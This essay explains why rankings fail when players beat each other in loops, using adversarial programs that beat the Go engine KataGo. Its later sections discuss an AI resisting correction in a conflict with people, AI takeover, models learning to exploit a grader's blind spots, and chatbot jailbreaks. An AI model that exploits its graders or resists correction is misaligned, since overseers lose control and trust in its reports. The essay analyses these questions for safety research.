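A ranking from strongest to weakest is a total order, which means that it places every player above or below every other and is transitive. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. For players who don't always win, the usual rule is that A ranks above B if A wins more than half of their games. Apart from ties, this rule gives a consistent ranking only if, whenever A wins at least half its games against B and B wins at least half against C, A also wins at least half against C. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*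 (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) calls this condition weak stochastic transitivity.

### What Elo ratings assume

On the Elo scale, if a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A draw counts as half a win, but the half point in komi nearly always prevents draws in Go, so the expected score is the chance of winning. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, a 2026 study of chess ratings, gives the example of a 200-point gap, which predicts a score of about 0.76 for the higher-rated player. After each game, each player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores.

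Solving the formula for d turns a win rate p into a rating gap:

d = 400 · log10(p / (1 − p))

On the Elo scale, a win rate of 97.3 per cent puts the adversary about 620 points above KataGo. If a beginner beats the adversary in 95 per cent of games, the beginner is about 510 points higher still, and would be expected to beat KataGo more than 99.8 per cent of the time.

Elo can also fail when there is no loop, because it assumes that A's rating lead over C equals A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) give a family of three-player examples in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 55 per cent of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95 per cent of the time. The right order is 1, 2, 3. But if all pairs play equally often, fitted Elo ratings follow the players' total scores.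 Player 2 averages 0.45 + 0.95 = 1.40 wins per round and player 1 only 1.10, so Elo ranks player 2 first.

Ratings also become unreliable over long chains of comparisons. When Wang and colleagues rated the AlphaZero replica indirectly, they got 3,174 starting from one older program, GnuGo, and 3,813 starting from another, Pachi. The best human had 3,845 on the same scale. On a perfect Elo scale the starting point would not matter, though some of the difference may come from poor estimates of the older programs' strength.

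### The loops in the Go results

If three players form a loop in which each usually beats the next, they fail even the weakest condition for a ranking. The experiments with Go programs measured some of the matchups in such loops, and the results of the others are inferred from the players' general strength.

| Adversary and victim | Adversary beats victim | Victim beats human | Human beats adversary |
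|---|---|---|---|
| Pass adversary, 2022 network without search | Measured: 99.9% of 1,048 games | Inferred | Measured: a novice won 2 of 2 |
| Cyclic adversary, 2022 network at 4,096 visits | Measured: 97.3% of 1,000 games | Inferred | Measured: a novice won 2 of 2 |
| Gift adversary, December 2023 network at 512 visits | Measured: 91% | Inferred | Inferred |
| Double-cut adversary, December 2023 network at 4,096 visits | Measured: 65% | Inferred | Inferred |
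| Large-ring adversary, May 2024 network at 65,536 visits | Measured: 56% | Inferred | Inferred |
| Atari adversary, v9 at 512 visits | Measured: 81% | Inferred | Inferred |
| Fine-tuned cyclic adversary, transformer at 65,536 visits | Measured: 78% | Measured: won 2 of 3 against professionals | Inferred |

The victim can safely be assumed to beat the human even where nobody measured it. Bots running a slightly weaker KataGo network than the 2022 one, without any search, held 31st, 32nd and 35th place on the KGS server, so a novice would have almost no chance against the 2022 network in ordinary play. It is less certain that a human would beat the later adversaries. They are probably weak too, because they trained only against engines and were developed from the first cyclic adversary, which reached only about 17 kyu against the public.

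The nine rounds of attack and defence contain a loop of three programs in which every result was observed directly. The original cyclic adversary beats the 2022 network, that network beats v9 in ordinary play, and v9 usually beats the original adversary unless v9 searches very little, as Tseng and colleagues found. At 4,096 visits, two of the three programs are superhuman.

Handicaps lead to the same contradiction. Shin Jin-seo needed two stones to beat KataGo, while Pelrine gave a KataGo bot nine stones and won. If one stone is worth one rank, Pelrine should be eleven ranks above Shin. They played different versions of KataGo, but no difference between versions could explain that gap.

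### Separating ratings from loops

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, showed how to split a table of results into a part that ratings can explain and a part that they can't. The method first converts each win rate p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). An even match has log-odds of 0, and swapping the players only changes the sign. On this scale, Elo predicts that the log-odds of a pairing equal the difference between two ratings. (One unit is about 174 Elo points.) Any complete table of log-odds then splits in exactly one way:

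log-odds that i beats j = r(i) − r(j) + c(i, j)

The rating r(i) is the average of player i's log-odds against every player in the table, counting its log-odds against itself as 0. The cyclic part c(i, j) is what remains of i's log-odds against j after subtracting the rating difference r(i) − r(j). Each player's cyclic parts sum to zero over all opponents.

The following example is illustrative. The adversary's win rate against KataGo is the measured one, but the other two figures are invented.

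| Pairing | Win rate | Log-odds | Rating difference | Cyclic part | Win rate from ratings alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary against KataGo | 97.3% | 3.58 | −0.89 | 4.48 | 29% |
| KataGo against novice | 99.9% | 6.91 | 2.43 | 4.48 | 92% |
| Novice against adversary | 95% | 2.94 | −1.53 | 4.48 | 18% |

The adversary's rating is (3.58 − 2.94) / 3 = 0.21. The same calculation gives KataGo 1.11 and the novice −1.32. These ratings put KataGo first, as most people would expect, and the novice last. But they predict the wrong winner in two of the three pairings, and the cyclic part is larger than every rating difference.

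The log-odds around the loop add up to 13.44, three times the cyclic part. If ratings explained the results, the sum would be zero, because the rating differences around a loop cancel out. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo can reproduce a whole table of win rates only if the sum is zero for every set of three players.

These ratings are the least-squares fit to the log-odds. Standard Elo fits win probabilities instead, and here it separates the players even less. Balduzzi and colleagues show that Elo ratings make each player's predicted total score match the actual one. In the example, the adversary scores 1.023 wins per round, KataGo 1.026 and the novice 0.951. These totals are so close that all three ratings are within about 20 Elo points of each other, and Elo predicts a nearly even game between KataGo and the novice.

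*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) points out that a cyclic part produces a loop only when it outweighs the ratings. With the ratings above, it must exceed 1.53. At 1.2, the adversary would beat both others and KataGo would beat the novice, so the three could be ranked, though in a misleading order. Something similar may apply to v9 at 65,536 visits. The adversary a9 wins 42 per cent of its games against v9, so there is strictly no loop, but that is still far more than such a weak player should win.

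With more than three players, one number can't describe all the loops. According to *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024), the cyclic part for m players has (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 independent components, so one number is enough for three players, but a hundred players require 4,851. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore approximate the cyclic part by giving each player a short list of numbers alongside the rating.

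They tried this on eight Go programs from the original AlphaGo study: seven versions of AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. Three of the eight formed a loop. A version of AlphaGo with a value network won 70 per cent of its games against a version with a policy network. The policy-network version won all its games against Zen, but Zen won 60 per cent of its games against the value-network version. Elo predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings, while adding two numbers per player made all three predictions correct. Nobody had trained these programs to exploit one another, so loops in Go existed before the adversarial attacks, but the loop with the cyclic adversary is far more lopsided.

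Loops can arise even when everyone is consistent. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives an example with three judges, who rank three options in the orders a-b-c, b-c-a, and c-a-b. Two of the three judges prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. In Go, different skills decide different pairings. KataGo beats the novice through ordinary fighting, the adversary beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges rings, and the novice beats the adversary because the adversary's general play is poor.

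### The spinning-top model

Ratings would be of little use if loops were common at every level. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that in games people enjoy, loops become rarer as skill increases. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top. Its height represents general strength, and its width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in loops at that strength. The top is widest at fairly low skill and narrows towards perfect play. It also narrows at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything.

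One argument is based on what keeps a game interesting. Players want practice to help them win, so better players must usually beat worse ones. They also want a choice of styles, and some styles counter others. Among weak players, a well-chosen style can decide the game, but stronger players know how to answer more styles, so general skill matters more in their games.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains extremely long loops of players, in which each player beats the next and the last beats the first. In their proof, both players spend the opening placing stones on their own half of the board in a pattern that encodes their identity. They then look up the pair in a prearranged table, and whichever player it lists as the loser deliberately loses. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, and half a Go board has room for at least 2^1000 identities, so there is a loop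 at least that long. These players would do badly against anyone outside the arrangement. The proof therefore supports the claim that long loops exist among players of middling skill, but it doesn't show that loops get shorter among stronger players.

The study's evidence comes from experiments with nine games. In most of them, the researchers created about 1,000 players by running search programs at different depths and with different random choices, including some programs that tried to lose. They sorted the players into groups called Nash clusters. The first cluster contains the players in an equilibrium mixture, a mix of players that no single player can beat on average. The researchers removed those players, found a new equilibrium among the rest, and repeated the process. The order of the clusters measures strength, and the size of each cluster measures how much players of that strength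 beat one another in loops. In all nine games, the largest clusters contained players of medium strength.

Human games show a similar shape. *JiangJun* (2023) analysed more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, and found the most non-transitivity at middle ratings. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) also found the spinning-top shape, whether it measured strength by rating or by win rate. But the chess study treated each band of ratings as one player, so its averages would not reveal a generally weak player who always beats one grandmaster.

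### Do the Go results refute the model?

Wang and colleagues present their result as a challenge to the model. If Go becomes more transitive with skill, comparisons involving a player as strong as KataGo should mostly be transitive, but the team found a large loop.

In the spinning-top picture, loops run around the top at one height, so it has no place for a loop that runs from the tip to the bottom and back. The loop involving KataGo and the adversary does this, since average results put KataGo near the tip and the adversary near the bottom. The claim that the top narrows toward its tip can still hold, because it concerns players of similar strength, and the adversary is far weaker than KataGo in general.

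The formal versions of the model give different answers. The stricter one divides all players into layers, and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats a novice, and the novice beats the adversary, so all three must be in the same layer. So must every other player who beats the adversary and loses to KataGo, which includes most people between beginner and professional. Such a division is still possible, but it gives almost no information about who is stronger.

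Czarnecki and colleagues use Nash clusters because they don't claim that real games have such neat layers. A whole cluster does at least as well as any later one when both choose their best mixture of players. But a single member can lose to a member of a later cluster, so a strong player's loss to a weak one doesn't contradict this version.

Nash clusters, however, place the adversary among the strongest players because it beats KataGo, even though nearly everyone else beats it. In the three-player example, the equilibrium mixture contains roughly a third of each player, so all three share the first cluster. If a professional who beats the adversary and loses to KataGo joins them, the novice drops out, because the professional does better against everyone. The first cluster then consists of KataGo, the professional and the adversary.

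A first cluster of three players is still small, and the model allows some variety among the strongest players. The Go results would refute the model only if they showed that loops are at least as common among the strongest players as in the middle, and the known attacks are far too few to show that. The loop between the original adversary, the 2022 network and v9 comes closest because two of its members are superhuman, but beginners beat the original adversary.

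The Go results show that the evidence for the model was narrow. The experiments used Go only on 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 boards, whereas the cyclic adversary built winning rings only on boards of 12 by 12 and larger. None of the sampled Go programs had been trained to beat a particular opponent, so the experiments were unlikely to find a specialist. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that training can find such specialists, which are very weak but still beat the chosen opponents, and mention the exploits that people found against OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

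KataGo may be near the tip in the sense that it usually gives away few points, as Morse believes. But a perfect player would have no losing matchup, and the results show that KataGo has one against a program that can hardly play, so it is not near the tip in that sense.

### Why ratings still predict ordinary games

Bertrand and colleagues tested how well ratings fit 4.7 million chess games between strong players on the website Lichess and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II. For each player, they fitted one number for strength and another for consistency, which measures how reliably the player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. When they used only pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the fitted results were fully transitive. StarCraft was less transitive than chess, even with more than 200 games per pair.

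Loops like the one with the adversary hardly affect such data because they involve so few pairings. If the results of 100 players fit their ratings, except that one of the weakest beats KataGo, the ratings would be badly wrong for only one of the 4,950 pairs. If all pairs count equally, the losses would lower KataGo's rating by only about 23 Elo points, using the figures from the worked example. But if the adversary played KataGo thousands of times and nobody else, their ratings would reflect little except that matchup.

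KataGo's networks have no special knowledge of one another's weaknesses, so their ratings usually predict the results of games between them well. Wang and colleagues chain such results together to compare KataGo with humans, and state that the method "critically assumes the transitivity of Elo at high levels of play". This assumption fails when a player chooses a strategy based on who the opponent is.

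Even ordinary players can be misranked if they are rated against a single opponent. *CHSM8* (2026), a study of chess programs, first rated its models by their games against a weakened version of the engine Stockfish. One model got 1,890 points and two rivals got 2,001 and 2,021, so it should have scored about 35 and 32 per cent against them, but it scored 57.5 and 56.1 per cent. A new fit to all 64,746 games between the 20 players raised the ratings of the study's own models by about 115 points and put this one ahead of both rivals. In this case, a single scale still worked better once it used results against many opponents.

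### Other measures of strength

A player's average result over a population depends on who is in the population, so it can change even when no player's skill does. In the worked example, KataGo ranks above the adversary. Adding a second, identical copy of KataGo raises the adversary's rating to 1.06 and lowers KataGo's to 0.83, which puts the adversary in first place. Adding a second copy of the novice instead puts the adversary far below KataGo.

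Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging to remove this effect. It scores players by their average log-odds against an equilibrium mixture, which gives several identical players the same total weight as one. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) extends this protection against copies to games with more than two players and to games where one side's gain isn't necessarily the other's loss. But in the worked example, Nash averaging gives KataGo, the adversary and the novice a score of zero. The equal scores are correct in the sense that each player has an opponent that usually beats it, but they are useless to anyone looking for a strong training partner.

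A player's exploitability is how much more often the best possible opponent would beat it than would beat a perfect player. It doesn't depend on which other players are in the population, and it gives each player one number, so it always produces a total order. But it barely separates KataGo, the strongest Go engine in the world, from a novice. At 4,096 visits, KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.473 out of a possible 0.5, because the adversary wins 97.3 per cent of the time. The novice's is at least 0.499, because KataGo wins 99.9 per cent of their games.

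The figure for KataGo is also only a lower bound, since a better adversary may exist. An adversary that wins less than half its games, as a9 did against v9 at 65,536 visits, gives no useful bound. The effort needed to find an exploit provides some of the information this figure lacks. Almost any club player can beat a novice without preparation, whereas the cyclic adversary needed hundreds of GPU-days of training to beat KataGo.

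A network can also be stronger on average but easier to exploit. The 2022 network beats v9 in ordinary play, but v9 is harder for an outsider to exploit at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues distinguish average-case from worst-case performance for this reason. Average results are more useful for choosing an engine to analyse normal games, while exploitability matters more if opponents can study the engine and choose how to play against it.

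Another option is a partial order, which ranks one player above another only if the first does at least as well as the second against every opponent and better against at least one. Other pairs stay unranked. This never hides a bad matchup, but it can leave few pairs ranked. KataGo does better than the novice against almost every opponent, but the novice does better against the adversary, so KataGo doesn't rank above the novice.

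Recent methods try to keep more of the order. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds a table of counter relationships to ordinary ratings, to account for styles that beat particular other styles. Okahara and colleagues fit ratings and loops together and estimate how certain each is. They report the results as a ranking of blocks and as a graph. The ranking puts players in the same block if the evidence doesn't support a finer order. The graph has an arrow from winner to loser for each pair where the direction is clear enough.

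The method was tested on records of dominance between animals, but both forms would suit Go. In the worked example, the three players would share a block, and the graph would show the loop as three arrows. With more players, the blocks could still separate most professionals from most amateurs if the method allowed a few exceptions. If it allowed none, adding the adversary would put nearly all the professionals and amateurs in one block with KataGo.

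## What the defeats imply about more capable AI

KataGo's defeats started two debates that extend beyond Go. One is whether a program that loses like this should be called superhuman. The other is whether people could defeat a much more capable AI in the same way, by finding something it badly misjudges.

### The dispute over "superhuman"

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 explainer by a writer using the name Taran, takes the strict view stated in its title. Taran judges by the match score, wherever the winner's knowledge came from. Taran wanted people to stop talking about Go as they do about chess, and to talk about it more like the video game StarCraft.

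Most researchers set a lower bar. Wang and colleagues call a program superhuman once its estimated rating exceeds the best human's. They changed "professional-level" in their paper's title to "superhuman" after the cyclic attack beat KataGo running much longer searches. In July 2024 Gleave said in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that the team had started saying "typically superhuman". David Wu called strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". In 2026 Nate Morse told Lantz that KataGo is "100% superhuman", though he also believed there were many ways to exploit it.

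People writing about AI in general often call Go programs "superhuman" without qualification. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind research plan, cites AlphaGo's results and describes superhuman performance in Go as "convincingly demonstrated" to support the claim that AI can keep improving past the level of the best humans. Average results are enough to support that claim. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses AlphaGo as an example of a program that discovered moves people had not considered, which would still be true if the program had a blind spot in other positions.

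Much of this disagreement is about words, since Taran, Gleave and Wu would all have expected the KataGo of early 2023 to beat an unprepared professional and to lose to a strong amateur who knew the ring trick. Another dispute was entirely about Taran's wording in a post that originally described Go as "unsolved". Commenters objected that a solved game is one whose result under perfect play is known, and Taran changed the wording.

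Some of the disagreements are factual, though. One commenter thought only KataGo had the weakness, and withdrew the objection when Tony Wang listed the results against other engines. Another factual question is whether the newest KataGo networks still have the weakness. Morse believes training has removed it, but this has not been tested.

The hardest factual question is whether the best human players have similar blind spots. Taran doubts it, and expects that a program trained against the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would find flaws that only another top grandmaster could use. *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, a LessWrong discussion from February 2023, similarly doubted that people could easily learn a strange strategy that beats Go professionals, and pointed out that people already have plenty of incentive to look for one.

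Another participant answered with a thought experiment in which a program plays a professional, travels back in time and plays the same professional again, millions of times. An amateur who studied the games might find that the professional makes the same oversight whenever a certain kind of position comes up. Nobody has searched a human player for weaknesses like this, so the absence of known exploits against humans is weak evidence that none exist. In his phrase about the worst cases, Wu compares KataGo with a human worst case that nobody has measured, although KataGo is clearly worse than an amateur at the ring positions the adversary found.

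### From a lost game to a lost conflict

One participant in the same discussion drew a hopeful conclusion from KataGo's defeats. The first superintelligent AI would probably have several such holes too, and people could use them as a third line of defence if it resisted correction. The argument needs five premises:

1. Even an AI far more capable than its opponents badly misjudges some situations.
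2. Its opponents can find one of these situations in time.
3. They can bring it about while the AI is pursuing its own aims.
4. The mistake is large enough to decide the conflict.
5. The AI doesn't notice and correct the mistake first.

The premise that a more capable AI would still misjudge some situations is well supported. Wang and colleagues knew before they started that KataGo must have weak spots, because perfect play is out of reach in a game as large as Go. Any AI that acts in a more complicated world must have weak spots for the same reason. The other four premises held in Go under conditions that might be absent in a real conflict.

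KataGo's network did not change while the adversary trained against it. One participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that human experts who lose to a trick remember the loss or hear about it, whereas a Go program keeps losing until somebody retrains it. An AI that remembered its defeats and could work out what had gone wrong would be harder to beat with a repeatable trick like the ring, though memory is no guarantee, since people sometimes fall for the same manipulation repeatedly.

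The results also depend on which side trains last. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, each newly trained victim soon beat the latest adversary in nearly every game. The final adversary did well against the final victim because the researchers had stopped training the victim. If they had trained the victim once more before the deciding games, it would probably have won nearly all of them. An AI that can adapt during a conflict might be the side that trains last.

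The adversary also had unlimited practice and could check KataGo's likely reply to any move. An AI in control of its own weights could refuse this access. Before any conflict, though, its developers would normally hold copies and could search them for weaknesses, as the Go researchers did. If they found one, they would have to choose between repairing it and leaving it in place to use against the AI later, when criminals or hostile governments could find it too.

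Practice also makes failure cheap. Pelrine failed more than 20 times with the double-cut ring before it beat a patched network. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a player has a 5 per cent chance of winning each game, 21 games give a 66 per cent chance of at least one win. A Go player who loses can start another game, but people who tried and failed to disable a hostile AI might not get a second chance, and the attempt would show it what they were planning.

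Go's fixed rules helped the attacker as well. KataGo could not refuse to play, take two turns in a row or interfere with the adversary's computer. The rules also made it possible to train the adversary, because they determine exactly who has won and a computer can play out a whole game quickly. No equally exact and fast simulator exists for a struggle over computer networks or political institutions. People could build an approximate one, but a plan that worked in it might depend on a detail that differs in reality, and the AI could change the situation in ways that were impossible in the simulator.

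The mistake about rings was worth more than a nine-stone handicap to Pelrine, and most of KataGo's mistakes are tiny by comparison. Morse told Lantz that Shin Jin-seo, when commenting on championship games, sometimes rejects a KataGo recommendation as an error. But Shin still needed two extra stones to win the match in Seoul. Finding a mistake in a stronger opponent's play is therefore much easier than finding one that decides the result.

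A general AI might survive its worst mistake if it had many copies working on separate tasks. But copies of one network have the same weaknesses, so a trick that worked on one might work on all of them.

### Does the attacker need access, and can the defender keep up?

Some evidence from Go makes these conditions look less strict. Pelrine beat a top KataGo bot on a public server without access to its network, and other people have used the ring trick against FineArt, whose code is not public. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop an attack on an open program and use it on a closed one. An AI that kept its own weights secret might therefore still be vulnerable if its opponents could practise on a similar system.

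How similar it would have to be is unclear. The engines that lost to the trick all learned in much the same way as KataGo. Even against these engines, the adversary rarely won without retraining, whereas Pelrine could adapt the idea to a new opponent. To do the same against a future AI, people would need to understand its weakness as well as Pelrine understood this one, and Morse sees no reason to expect that they could. He told Lantz that the ring trick became famous because it was easy for humans to understand, and that KataGo probably misjudges other kinds of position that are much harder to explain.

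The discovery also required a great deal of machine help. Players had used KataGo for years without finding the trick, and training the adversary that revealed it took more than 2,000 GPU-days. In a report on Shin's second game, 羊城晚报 explained that when an AI leaves an unsettled group alone, its human opponent can be almost certain that it has an answer ready. That is usually a sensible assumption, but KataGo also leaves its ring alone when it has no answer, which may be one reason people missed the trick. The weaker side in these games was an amateur with the results of a large computer search. People facing a hostile AI would need a search tool that it could not sabotage.

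The evidence from repairs is mixed. KataGo's patch stopped the original attack, but new versions of the attack beat three patched networks. Tseng and colleagues conclude that any fixed attack is easy to block, but that attackers still have the advantage because they can look for a new one. Morse finds such attacks "kind of boring" because they only work on the current KataGo. That description fits each variant, but the general idea of capturing a ring still worked after several repairs.

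The balance between attack and defence also depends on who has more computing power. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took far more computation than training against them. A defender who waits to be attacked only has to do the training, but must lose some games first. To find the attacks in advance, the defender has to do the search as well. An AI with far more computing power than its opponents could search itself for weaknesses, and might find the easy ones before they did. The Go researchers had enough computing power to train a new adversary whenever they wanted one, so their experiments are weak evidence about a conflict in which the stronger player also has most of the computing power.

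An AI could also have blind spots and win anyway. A participant in the LessWrong discussion summarised the usual reply, which is that an AI would need only some resistance to attackers who can't see inside it to take over the world. The original poster answered that the fragility was inconclusive evidence that deep learning is worse than human intelligence in some general way. If it is, the deficit should also appear elsewhere and make a takeover less likely. KataGo is a poor example for that answer, because it still beat everyone who had not prepared for its blind spot.

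### Capability and reliability in the worst case

The researchers at FAR AI draw a different lesson, mainly about AI systems that people rely on. They argue that making a system more capable does not by itself make it reliable when somebody chooses its inputs to make it fail.

Average results can hide such a failure almost completely. Suppose a Go program wins every game except those with a large, unsafe ring, and that 0.1 per cent of ordinary games contain one. It wins 99.9 per cent of ordinary games but none against an opponent who can always create such a ring. Fixing the flaw would raise its win rate in ordinary games by only 0.1 percentage points, so training on those games provides very little pressure to fix it.

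Tseng and colleagues think Go should have been a favourable case for reliability. The programs are far better than humans on average, and the rules limit the moves an attacker can make. Playing well already means resisting an opponent, so a program should not have to give up ordinary strength to become harder to exploit. The defenders also had a clear first target, an attack simple enough to explain to a novice. Because the defences they tried still fell short, Tseng and colleagues expect reliability to be harder to achieve in more open-ended uses of AI. Wang and colleagues had similarly chosen KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

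The defeats refute the idea that sufficient capability always brings reliability, but they don't show that the two are unrelated. KataGo became harder to beat when it searched longer, and more training data has made some image classifiers harder to fool. In the discussion under *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, one of the researchers wrote that the experiments had led them to expect less improvement from scale than they had before.

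The post applies the argument to AI systems that supervise other AI systems. In many proposals for keeping advanced AI under control, one model grades another's work, and the second model trains to get high grades. If the grader has a blind spot, the second model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. The conditions from Go are easier to meet here than in an open conflict, because the grader stays the same between updates and the model in training gets very many attempts, each with a score.

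A critic replied that people can correct the grader whenever the model learns to fool it, which mainly requires more human feedback. The researcher agreed that this may work when people can judge the results themselves, but not when the work is too complicated for them to check. Even in Go, where players could see who had won, each repair to KataGo worked only until a new variant of the attack got around it, which supports the worry about repeated corrections.

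Two computer scientists outside the team commented on the 2024 results in Scientific American. Stephen Casper of MIT called them some of the strongest evidence so far that it is hard to make advanced models behave robustly as desired. Huan Zhang of the University of Illinois thought the most important lesson was how poorly people understand the systems they build. Zhang said the results might "superficially suggest" that people will keep important cognitive advantages over AI for some time.

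### Are Go engines unusually fragile?

Wang and colleagues recommend attacking strong AI systems in other settings, but acknowledge that Go programs may be "unusually vulnerable". That is plausible because KataGo learned almost entirely from its own games, in which large unsafe rings hardly ever appeared. It also can't work out a rule in words and then check a position against it.

A 3-dan amateur in the LessWrong discussion suspected that Go programs, which combine quick judgements with a search, may be unable to find "theorems" about the game in a fully correct form. One such theorem is that when two groups race to capture each other, the one with more liberties normally wins. A player who knows this rule can see that 21 liberties beat 20 without reading the race out, which would mean looking 40 moves ahead. An AI that can state general rules and apply them exactly might avoid mistakes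 such as misjudging these races.

Wu's double-counting theory suggests that the problem could extend beyond Go. The faulty method is simple and gives the right answer in almost every normal game, and the same thing could happen in any field where a simpler, wrong rule fits nearly all the training data. Taran saw the Go programs' mistake as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to learn the same basic concepts. Wu answered that both ways of counting are simple, and that ordinary games contain too few large rings to favour the right one. Broader training data would remove some of these mistakes, but nobody could be sure it covered every case.

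There is also some evidence from chess. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a study of human and machine teams in chess, cites the Go attack as proof that even superhuman networks can develop blind spots, and mentions chess problems that people can reason out but superhuman programs find difficult. These problems are single positions that somebody set up, so they don't show that a weak player could steer a chess engine into one. Earlier work cited in the study got better results on such problems by combining several different programs. This might also help in Go if the programs did not all share the same mistake.

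*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) tested programs for the card game Legends of Code and Magic. Programs that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. Strength in ordinary matches was a poor guide to reliability in this game too. The evidence is limited because the study trained only one attacker against each defence and covered only the battle phase, not the part in which players choose their cards.

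Language models are a more important comparison. Gleave told Scientific American that if researchers can't solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, there is little prospect of soon fixing jailbreaks, the prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training. The GPT-Red results of 2026 were more encouraging than his forecast, though only on fixed tests, and language models, like Go engines, still fail when people attack them. But a simple domain isn't necessarily easier to defend. A Go program faces its opponent alone for hundreds of moves, and one mistake can lose the game. A company that runs a chatbot can filter suspicious requests, block users who keep probing it and update the model during an attack.
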